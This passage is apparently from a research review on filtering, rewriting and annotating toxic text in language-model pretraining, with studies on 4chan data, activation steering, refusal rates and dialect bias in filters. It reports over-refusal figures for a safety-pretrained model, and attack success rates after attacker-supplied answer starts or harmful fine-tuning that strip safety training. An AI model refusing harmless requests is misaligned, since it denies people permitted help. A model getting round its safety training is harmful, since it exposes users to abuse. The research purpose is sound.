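where t is the version's toxicity according to a classifier called Detoxify, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of short hateful statements and fine-tuned existing models on the results. They then had each model continue each toxic prompt 25 times. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5 on Detoxify. For GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2, fine-tuning lowered it from 0.54 to 0.18. The abstract gives the starting value as 0.42, which is actually the score of the best earlier methods. For three larger models, the probability fell from 0.59–0.79 to 0.13–0.16.

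The instruction to rewrite achieved little without the second model. With one version per text, GPT2-XL scored 0.48 after training on rewrites made with the instruction alone, and 0.26 when the pipeline also suppressed tokens. But suppression made almost no difference when the rewriting model had 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, so a developer with a capable rewriting model may not need it.

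In these experiments, fine-tuning on rewritten statements changed the behavior of GPT2-XL, which had already learned from ordinary web text, including abuse. The results don't show what a model would learn if it were pretrained from scratch on a corpus of rewritten web pages, or whether rewriting hateful statements works better than deleting them. The same classifier shaped the training text and scored the results, as in Korbak and colleagues' tagging experiment.

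### Rewriting whole pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote pages from FineWeb-Edu on a much larger scale. They gave each page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), taking the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss fewer harmful pages. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. This produced about 100 billion tokens of what they call recontextualised text.

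Llama's instructions were to introduce sensitive ideas with context, explain why they are sensitive, and make each sentence safe when read alone. If the rewriting succeeds, a sentence filter like Dolma's should have nothing to delete. But the last instruction makes it hard to quote abuse, even in a text that condemns it.

One example in the paper is a rewrite of a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page describes the three victims' bodies and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The opening that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the date and the souvenir trade, and adds trees, which the original caption does not mention.

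The team treated pages that scored 4 or 5 differently, using them as raw material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and for articles of moral education. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. Every model received the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and then further training on school mathematics, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

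| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with refusal dialogues and moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering, but filtering and rewriting together made it safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on safe pages never learns how to respond to unsafe ones. But their filter removed every page with a score above 0, even slightly sensitive ones, so the result is weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst pages.

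The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the information on the harmful pages. Rewriting them added a lot of explanatory, educational text, and the team did not test whether harmless pages rewritten in the same style would have helped as much. The refusal dialogues and moral education lowered the rate by another 13.6 percentage points, although they preserve little of the original pages' content.

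In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested when to introduce the rewritten pages and refusals. They trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe pages only and adding the other material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They trained a fourth model on safe pages only.

The best time to introduce the new material depends on how the developer plans to run the model. With ordinary text generation, the models that received it after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before post-training, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning worked best when the team also tagged harmful text during training and used a search method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

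Sam and colleagues also found some evidence that filtering loses facts. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the model trained on rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7%, while the one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. Missing facts can't fully explain this gap, because the model that started on the new material 60% of the way through training scored only 5.8%, even though its mix included that material for the last 240 billion tokens.

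Preserving facts can be dangerous. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented drug effects. The models were allowed to output that a drug causes heart failure, because a patient might need to know, but not which drug someone could use to cause it. The team either removed statements of the second kind or rewrote them to describe the outcome as dangerous.

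When the statements were removed, harmful requests succeeded 30.6% of the time if an attacker supplied the start of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after harmless further training. When the statements were rewritten instead, the rates were 43.0% and 62.0%, probably because a rewritten statement still links the drug to the harm. A rewrite can remove the contempt from an insult and keep the surrounding facts, but the facts in weapon-making instructions are themselves dangerous.

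### Adding commentary

Li and colleagues had more success with short safety notes. About every hundred words, they inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and the type of any harm. In the artificial world, adding these notes to the filtered text reduced the two success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu with these notes, and it resisted attacks better than the model from *Safety Pretraining*. This protection depends on the provider controlling how users retrain and run the model. Without that control, the success rate after deliberately harmful training rose from 7% to 79.5%.

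Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added longer comments, averaging 53 tokens. They first wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and harm. A language model then read part of a page and responded to it in the first person, citing the relevant articles. The team inserted each comment at a random point in the page and hid it from the tokens that followed, so the model being trained learned to continue the original text.

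They scored 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, and annotated all pages that scored 3 or more, which contained 5.5% of the tokens. They also annotated an equal amount of harmless text, so that annotations would not appear only beside harmful text.

The experiment compared untouched, filtered and annotated versions of the same corpus. For the filtered version, the team masked the loss on every token of the harmful pages, which has the same effect as discarding them. All the models then went through the same post-training on conversations written to follow the constitution.

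The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. On a multiple-choice test of whether models choose actions that fit the constitution, where guessing gives 25%, the model trained on untouched text scored 26%, the model trained on filtered text scored 30%, and the model that saw comments throughout pretraining scored 37%. A model that saw comments only near the end of pretraining scored 28%.

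At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the model with comments throughout scored 66.7% and the untouched model 55.2%. The filtered model also scored lower than both the model with comments throughout and the one with late comments. The filtered model was easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests than any of the annotated models. In moral dilemmas, the filtered and untouched models both gave most weight to learning and creativity and least to privacy and freedom.

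The model with comments throughout chose a risky action in such dilemmas 18.2 percentage points less often than the untouched model. At the smaller size, the difference was only 2.2 points. The untouched model did best, however, on dilemmas about whether an AI system should accept human correction.

This is good evidence that comments can teach a model values, but weak evidence about filtering. The comments, the post-training conversations and the main test all derive from the same constitution, and filtering doesn't teach that constitution. Attacks on the model that saw the comments both throughout and again at the end succeeded 39% of the time with ordinary post-training answers and 12% with the matching ones. The classifier also made many mistakes, so filtering removed a lot of harmless text and may have left nearly as much abuse as before.

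### Cost and errors

Generating the comments took Minder and colleagues about 13,000 GPU hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to train the 3-billion-parameter model. The same comments can be used for a model of any size, so they add proportionally less computing as models grow. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens, they would add around 9% to the computing needed for training. Rewriting the annotated pages in full would take more computing than commenting on them, because the pages averaged about 1,040 tokens and the model would have to generate some twenty times as much text.

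The classifier's mistakes also do more damage when flagged pages are rewritten. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 pages that the classifier had given the worst score. Claude agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were source code, domain ownership records, and safety data sheets for chemicals. A filter would remove a safety data sheet, and annotation would leave it intact but add a needless comment. The procedure in *Safety Pretraining* could turn it into a conversation in which an assistant refuses to help.

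A corpus full of warnings and refusals might also make a model too cautious. Maini and colleagues found no such effect in their main test. But Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, about twice the rate of their own models. The rate fell to 17.3% when they applied their own post-training to the same pretrained model, so most of the excess caution probably came from post-training rather than the rewritten pages.

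### The original voice

Models that rewrite text tend to make it more uniform. After GPT2-XL was trained on HSPD's rewrites, the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to length in its output was 0.22 instead of 0.46. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make text more formulaic and weaken its sarcasm and emotion. Commentary can become formulaic too. Early comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment often began with stock phrases or merely summarised the page, so the team repeatedly revised its instructions.

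Rewriting puts dialect especially at risk. The rewritten statements in Shao and colleagues' data used a slightly smaller vocabulary than the originals, which the team attributes partly to the loss of non-standard spellings. People use such spellings to disguise slurs, but also to write the way they speak. Toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English, so a rewriting program may receive a disproportionate amount of harmless text in that dialect and return it in standard English. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Such rewriting can misrepresent how a community writes, whereas a filter would only remove the text.

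Extremist writing poses a different problem, because its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and in what words. Arnett and colleagues report that when a text contained nothing but a toxic belief, their rewriting model turned it into an argument against that belief. An essay accusing a minority of plotting against the country would become an essay against prejudice. A model trained on the rewrite could learn why the accusation is wrong, but not how extremists make it, and the rewrite would leave out the kind of coded language that Nikolaev and Mattheis found in many of Dolma's hateful texts. A rewrite in reported speech, such as "the author claims that the minority controls the banks", would at least preserve the claim and attribute it to its author.

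Commentary preserves the extremist's exact words, so ordinary training also teaches the model to produce them. A developer could avoid this by masking the loss on the harmful page and training the model only on the comment. When Minder and colleagues tried this with their smaller model, the resulting model resisted attacks slightly better than the untouched model but scored about the same on the constitution test, so most of the comments' benefit on that test disappeared. They did not repeat the experiment at 3 billion parameters, where comments had much larger effects.

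## The case for leaving toxic text in

A developer can also leave abuse in the pretraining data and correct the model afterwards. People who favour this argue that a model that has never seen abuse cannot recognise it, and that many ways of correcting a model depend on the model doing so. On this view, a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it, even if the model writes more abuse before correction.

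Testing the argument takes three separate measurements, because a change to the training data can improve one and worsen another:

- Toxic generation is how often a model writes toxic text before any correction.
- Toxicity identification is how well it distinguishes toxic text from harmless text.
- Corrected toxicity is how often it writes toxic text once a correction is in place.

### Filtering C4 in 2021

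In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, filtering out every document that scored above a toxicity threshold on Perspective API. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

Like Shao and colleagues, they measured toxic generation as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, here using RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective. They also tried two corrections, PPLM and an output filter. PPLM trains a linear classifier on the model's internal representations and uses it to shift those representations away from toxicity as the model writes. The output filter generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier rates as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none passes. The table shows the results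 for toxic prompts.

| Training data | No correction | PPLM | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 76% | 31% |
| Documents up to 0.2 | 63% | Not tested | 16% |
| Documents up to 0.1 | 56% | Not tested | 13% |
| Documents up to 0.05 | 41% | 37% | 8% |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic generation but slightly worsened the identification of toxic text. PPLM's classifier had an F1 score of 0.78 on the unfiltered model's representations and 0.73 on those of the most heavily filtered model.

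Toxicity after correction also fell with stricter filtering, which counts against the argument for leaving toxic text in. PPLM worked about as well on the most heavily filtered model as on the unfiltered one. It cut the share of non-toxic prompts that got a toxic continuation by a little under half in both models, from 44% to 25% in the unfiltered one and from 17% to 9% in the filtered one.

The same table also gives some support to correcting after training. The output filter alone brought the unfiltered model down to 31%, lower than the strictest training filter achieved on its own. That training filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

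Human raters agreed that all these methods reduced toxicity, but they rated the remaining text as less toxic than Perspective did. After strong filtering or correction, most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". So when a model writes little abuse, its automatic score partly reflects the scorer's mistakes. The next two studies also rely on Perspective.

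### The trade-off between writing and recognising

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues examined both how models generate toxic text and how they identify it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its bad-word rule and on the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as web pages, books, research papers and code. Their filter discarded whole pages that scored above a Perspective toxicity threshold. They also tried C4's bad-word rule and an inverse filter that discarded the least toxic pages, those scoring below 0.06.

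To test toxicity identification, the team fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and ran it on four test sets. As with Wang and colleagues' probe, the score measures how reliably the model ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, and random guessing scores 50. They compared the models' question answering on about 30 datasets. The table gives the results for C4, with identification scores averaged over the four test sets.

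| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation, toxic prompts | Toxic generation, non-toxic prompts | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 88.9 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 88.3 | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 88.1 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 87.5 | −1.2% |
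| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 87.3 | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 84.3 | −2.7% |
| Bad-word rule | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 87.3 | Not reported |

Filtering made the models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. The pattern was the same on the Pile, with smaller effects. A threshold of 0.3 kept 60% of the data, reduced toxic generation on toxic prompts from 88.9% to 78.5%, and lowered the toxicity identification score from 88.6 to 86.2.

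Having less data probably did not cause the loss in toxicity identification. When Longpre and colleagues instead filtered C4 for quality, keeping text that resembles Wikipedia and books, one model trained on 46% of the data identified toxicity better than the unfiltered model. It also wrote more toxic text. But the team notes that the smaller amount of training text may explain the drop in question answering. They trained each model only once, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

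Even the most heavily filtered model identified most toxic text after fine-tuning, so a model can recognise at least some of what it has hardly seen. Its score on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of subtle statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Nearly all the decline was on DynaHate, a collection of hateful texts designed to be hard for classifiers, where its score on the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

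Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to make models good at identifying toxicity, and rely on later methods to reduce toxic generation. They did not test whether their models trained on less filtered text would be less toxic after those methods were applied.

### Adding 4chan to C4

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They started from the theory that a neural network can store a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. When the network has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Pushing the activations along one direction then also changes the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

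Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i, which they call its entanglement, as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" begins with an experiment on tiny models trained on artificial sequences. Each model had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, so the representations had to overlap. The average overlap, or entanglement, could not fall below 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples. Toxicity may be similarly rare and entangled in a model trained on a clean corpus, so steering the model away from it could damage unrelated abilities.

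The main experiment used the OLMo 1B architecture, with C4 as the clean text and posts from the forum 4chan as the almost entirely toxic text. The team kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the amount of 4chan text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

As the share of 4chan in the training data rose, the models became better at answering whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic. The team also trained linear probes on the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Probes for the model with 25% 4chan were more accurate than those for the model with none, by roughly 0.9 percentage points on average, and more heads had very accurate probes. When the team listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic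 for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model with 25% 4chan.

Probe accuracy supports the theory only indirectly, because it shows that toxicity is easier to detect in the activations but not that its direction overlaps less with the directions of other concepts. The team could not calculate entanglement for the larger models, because that requires knowing all the concepts a model represents.

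### What steering did

Li and colleagues mainly used inference-time intervention to correct the models. The method finds the attention heads whose activations best reveal toxicity, then shifts those activations away from the toxic direction each time the model produces a token, without changing the model's weights. They steered 30 heads at three strengths.

The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the correction harms the model's general ability to predict language.

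| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
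| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but at each steering strength it was less toxic. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

However, the same steering strength raised the 4chan model's loss more, so comparing models with similar loss is fairer. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering, and was much less toxic on ToxiGen and about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With medium steering, it was again much less toxic on ToxiGen than the C4 model with strong steering, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. At similar loss, the 4chan data therefore had a large benefit on ToxiGen and almost none on RealToxicityPrompts.

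More ordinary corrections also worked better on the 4chan model. An instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content reduced its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8, but hardly changed the C4 model's score. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of post-training in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, the score on the same test was 29.7 with no 4chan, 13.0 with 10% and 16.0 with 20%, at almost the same loss. The difference was smaller after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The score was then 28.0 with no 4chan and 25.8 with 10%.

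The DPO result is probably the most useful to developers, because many already use this kind of training and few steer activations. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, steering with fixed directions did poorly compared with prompting and fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference, 15 attacks out of 200, could be due to chance.

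Welbl and colleagues found that cleaner training data left models less toxic after correction, while Li and colleagues found the opposite as long as toxic text made up no more than 10% of the data. Welbl and colleagues made an already clean corpus cleaner, whereas Li and colleagues added a large amount of concentrated abuse. Both results could be right if it takes a lot of toxic text to improve a model's representation of toxicity enough to outweigh its greater tendency to write such text.

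### The base model without its correction

Adding 4chan data helps only if someone applies the correction and it stays in place. As with Token Inoculation, that requires the provider to keep control of the model. A company that publishes the weights of a base model (one without post-training) releases the uncorrected version, which in this experiment scored 46.1 instead of 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. Users could skip the steering, since it is a separate step when the model is used. DPO changes the weights, but further training can weaken its effect.

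A model that has seen harmful text may also return to bad behaviour more easily. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared small models that had trained on harmful examples before their safety training with small models that had not. When both groups received harmful training afterwards, the models with earlier exposure generally complied with harmful requests more often. They had seen the harmful examples shortly before safety training, rather than as forum posts during pretraining, so 4chan data could have a different effect.

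Models can also become easier to control without extra abusive text in their training data. Castillo and colleagues trained a model on FineWeb-Edu with a separate input that describes the content of the upcoming text. Developers can steer the model through this input, which conversation text cannot overwrite. The model responded more strongly to this steering than comparable open models did to prompts or changes in their activations, and it better resisted attempts to counteract the steering.

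### Leaving in and adding

Li and colleagues added 4chan text to their training data rather than comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same web pages, so their experiment tests filtering less directly than their paper's title suggests. The smallest share they added was 5%. Whether an unfiltered crawl contains that much toxic text depends on how it is counted. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of C4's documents score at least 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's training corpus. Yet in Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, which lacked the bad-word rule, the same threshold removed 24% of the data, though much of that text was surely milder than 4chan.

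A 4chan thread may also contain little of the context that surrounds an abusive comment on a useful page. In the trial report, the reporter's account and the readers' replies can show that a word is a slur and how people react to it. Toxic passages in ordinary pages might therefore teach a model to identify toxic text more efficiently than 4chan does, or they might be too rare to matter. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

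The models were also small and trained on far less text than current models. They scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The theory does not predict whether the benefit would grow or shrink in larger models, which have more dimensions but also represent more concepts. Li and colleagues call a 25% share of toxic text exaggerated and advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

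### Evidence from 2026

No direct replication of the 4chan experiment seems to have appeared, but several newer studies bear on the argument.

The clearest contrary result comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on about 8 million images, varying the share that was unsafe. On a test in which nine out of ten prompts were meant to produce unsafe images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe images, 20.6% when it contained 1.2%, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe for every model.

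Friedrich and colleagues also replaced the part of the system that interprets the prompt with a version trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. This reduced unsafe output to 13.0% for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images and to 9.6% for the model trained on none, so clean data remained an advantage after the correction. When they instead fine-tuned the original models on attractive, safe pictures, unsafe output rose in all of them. The model trained on no unsafe images still produced less unsafe output than the one trained on 9.6% unsafe images, though the gap narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

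This is a weak test of the theory about language models. The replacement part uses nothing the image generator learned about unsafe images, and the fine-tuning aimed at beauty rather than safety. The effect of the training data was also strongest for nudity and sexual content. For hate, Friedrich and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share of unsafe training images and the output.

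Studies of language models give mixed results. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests after post-training than an unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing text about AI, including stories of AI systems behaving badly, and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that mixing a small share of unsafe examples into further training made existing models less safe. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unsafe answers on one test rose from 32.0% to 40.7%. If harmful text does help, it probably has to come before the training that corrects harmful behavior.

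*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) supports the broader premise that pretraining data affects later correction. DPO can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, but the measured weakening on one set of unsafe prompts fell from 51.2 to 35.7 when the last 500 million tokens of pretraining came from a safety corpus instead of ordinary web text. That corpus was chosen to teach safety, so the result supports including explanations and good examples more than it supports leaving in raw abuse.

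Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining and then giving the model separate safety training.

### Pages, passages and recognition

Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. filtered whole pages, and Li et al. added a whole source, so their results do not show whether developers should remove whole pages or only toxic spans.

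The filtered models may have become worse at identifying toxic text because they saw less abuse, less text that reports, discusses or answers it, or both. Filtering could remove a lot of this discussion, because the pages that Longpre and colleagues' classifier rated as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average page in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile.

If page-level filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse mainly by removing discussion, cutting out only the abusive passages would preserve most of that ability. Span-level filtering would do similar damage if the loss comes mainly from removing the abuse itself. Models trained with SLUNG, which keeps abusive sentences as context without training the model to write them, identified abuse better than models trained with the same sentences deleted, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from the abuse itself. Refusing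 may require less exposure than identifying, since the model trained with token removal in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one.

Two studies acted on units smaller than a page. In one of them, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained very small models on about 100 million words of text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced stereotyping and slightly lowered scores on language tests. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores just as much but did not reduce stereotyping as much. The small loss of ability thus came from having less text, not from missing the toxic sentences in particular. They did not measure toxicity identification or corrected toxicity.

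*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which individual tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, and by up to a factor of three compared with correction methods such as DPO. Developers may therefore be able to greatly reduce toxic output without discarding pages.

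Recognising abuse and writing it also seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the weights that contributed most to harmful answers. The models then gave far fewer such answers but could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Further training on harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour, so the removal would not stop a determined user. But a model can recognise abuse without being good at writing it, which weakens the case for training on abusive text in the ordinary way.

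## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters can harm a group by removing text written in its dialect, which makes a model worse at processing that dialect. They can also remove text about the group, so the model has less information about it. A page may be in a group's dialect without being about the group, or the reverse. For example, a message in African American English may be about a broken phone, and an article on gay men's health is usually in standard English.

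### Dialect in C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with their version without the blocklist to see which varieties of English the blocklist removed. They considered identifying each page's writer infeasible and ethically questionable, so they estimated the page's dialect from its vocabulary.

The model they used for this comes from research on Twitter and is described in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017). Its makers matched millions of public tweets sent in the United States in 2013 to the racial and ethnic make-up of the census area each tweet came from. From these, the model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, Hispanic, Asian or White residents. It treats each text as a mixture of the four vocabularies and estimates the share of each. Dodge and colleagues assigned every page to the variety with the highest probability.

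| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The blocklist removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it. For instance, Black speakers have reclaimed one of the listed slurs, and it is less offensive from them than from a White speaker, but a word list cannot distinguish the two uses.

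Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the pages again with the same dialect model in *Data Caricatures*. They found 447,032 pages in African American English without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Even without the blocklist, such pages made up only 0.11% of the corpus.

The dialect model is not very reliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 texts that the model had labelled as African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or higher. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Song lyrics are also common. Without the blocklist, nearly 15% of the labelled pages share a sequence of at least eight tokens with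 known hip-hop lyrics.

The 42% figure is therefore a removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, including lyrics and lists of rappers. The rate for everyday writing by speakers of the dialect could be quite different. The model can also miss dialect that is present. A long article in standard English that quotes a few sentences of dialect probably counts as White-aligned, so if the blocklist removes the article, the figures do not reflect the loss of those quotations.

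The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect remained. Without the blocklist, the most common feature was leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running". In C4 that feature is much less common, and the most frequent features rank in a different order. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Training on C4 therefore exposes a model to little African American English, much of it imitation.

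### Dialect in later corpora

Deas and colleagues examined 12 corpora. Their figures for the three in the earlier comparison suggest that harm filters are only part of the explanation.

| Corpus | How it filters harmful text | Documents in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Deletes sentences with a classifier | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | No harm filter | 0.11% |
| C4 | Discards pages with a blocklist | 0.07% |
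| FineWeb | Blocks the addresses of adult sites | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | The same, then selects educational pages | 0.0009% |

FineWeb has a much milder harm filter than C4, yet its share of such documents is less than half of C4's. Selecting educational pages reduced the share to about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, a far greater relative loss than from C4's blocklist. Dolma has the highest share of the five, but this is weak evidence for its sentence filter, because it also includes Reddit posts and other sources that the web corpora lack.

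The team then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages that the dialect model rated as strongly African American or strongly White-aligned. Thirteen filters gave the African American pages lower average scores, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. The averages don't show how many pages a given threshold would remove, and the dialect labels contain the errors described above. Most of the filters scored transcripts of conversations in the dialect higher than tweets or lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

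Filters that don't target harmful text can also favour some writers over others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AboutMe* without inferring anyone's dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from that page. They then ran ten quality and language filters on a random page from each site. They did not test toxicity filters or look at race or gender.

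The quality filters mostly favoured text like the examples their developers had chosen as good writing. Filters trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites. One based on Reddit links favoured game developers and data scientists over home inspectors and estate agents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly but significantly lower. Individuals did better than organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. One set of quality rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

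Location mattered most for the filters that detect English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of names that the detector misclassified as another language. Others were bilingual, with an English text beside its translation. Filtering by paragraph is clearly better for bilingual pages, because it could keep the English paragraphs.

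### Text about a group

Dodge and colleagues also measured how C4's blocklist affected text about different groups. They used 22 word patterns to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated, ahead of words for race and ethnicity.

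The list's compilers intended some of these removals, because pornographic sites use the same words. But when the team read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. In their larger sample of removed pages, the team found groups of pages about medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist removed a lot of pornography, but also much of the ordinary writing that could have taught a model that being gay is not a pornographic subject.

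Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed how developers filter, and also compared which people are mentioned in the text that seven filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, found the names of people, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database derived mainly from Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

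| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
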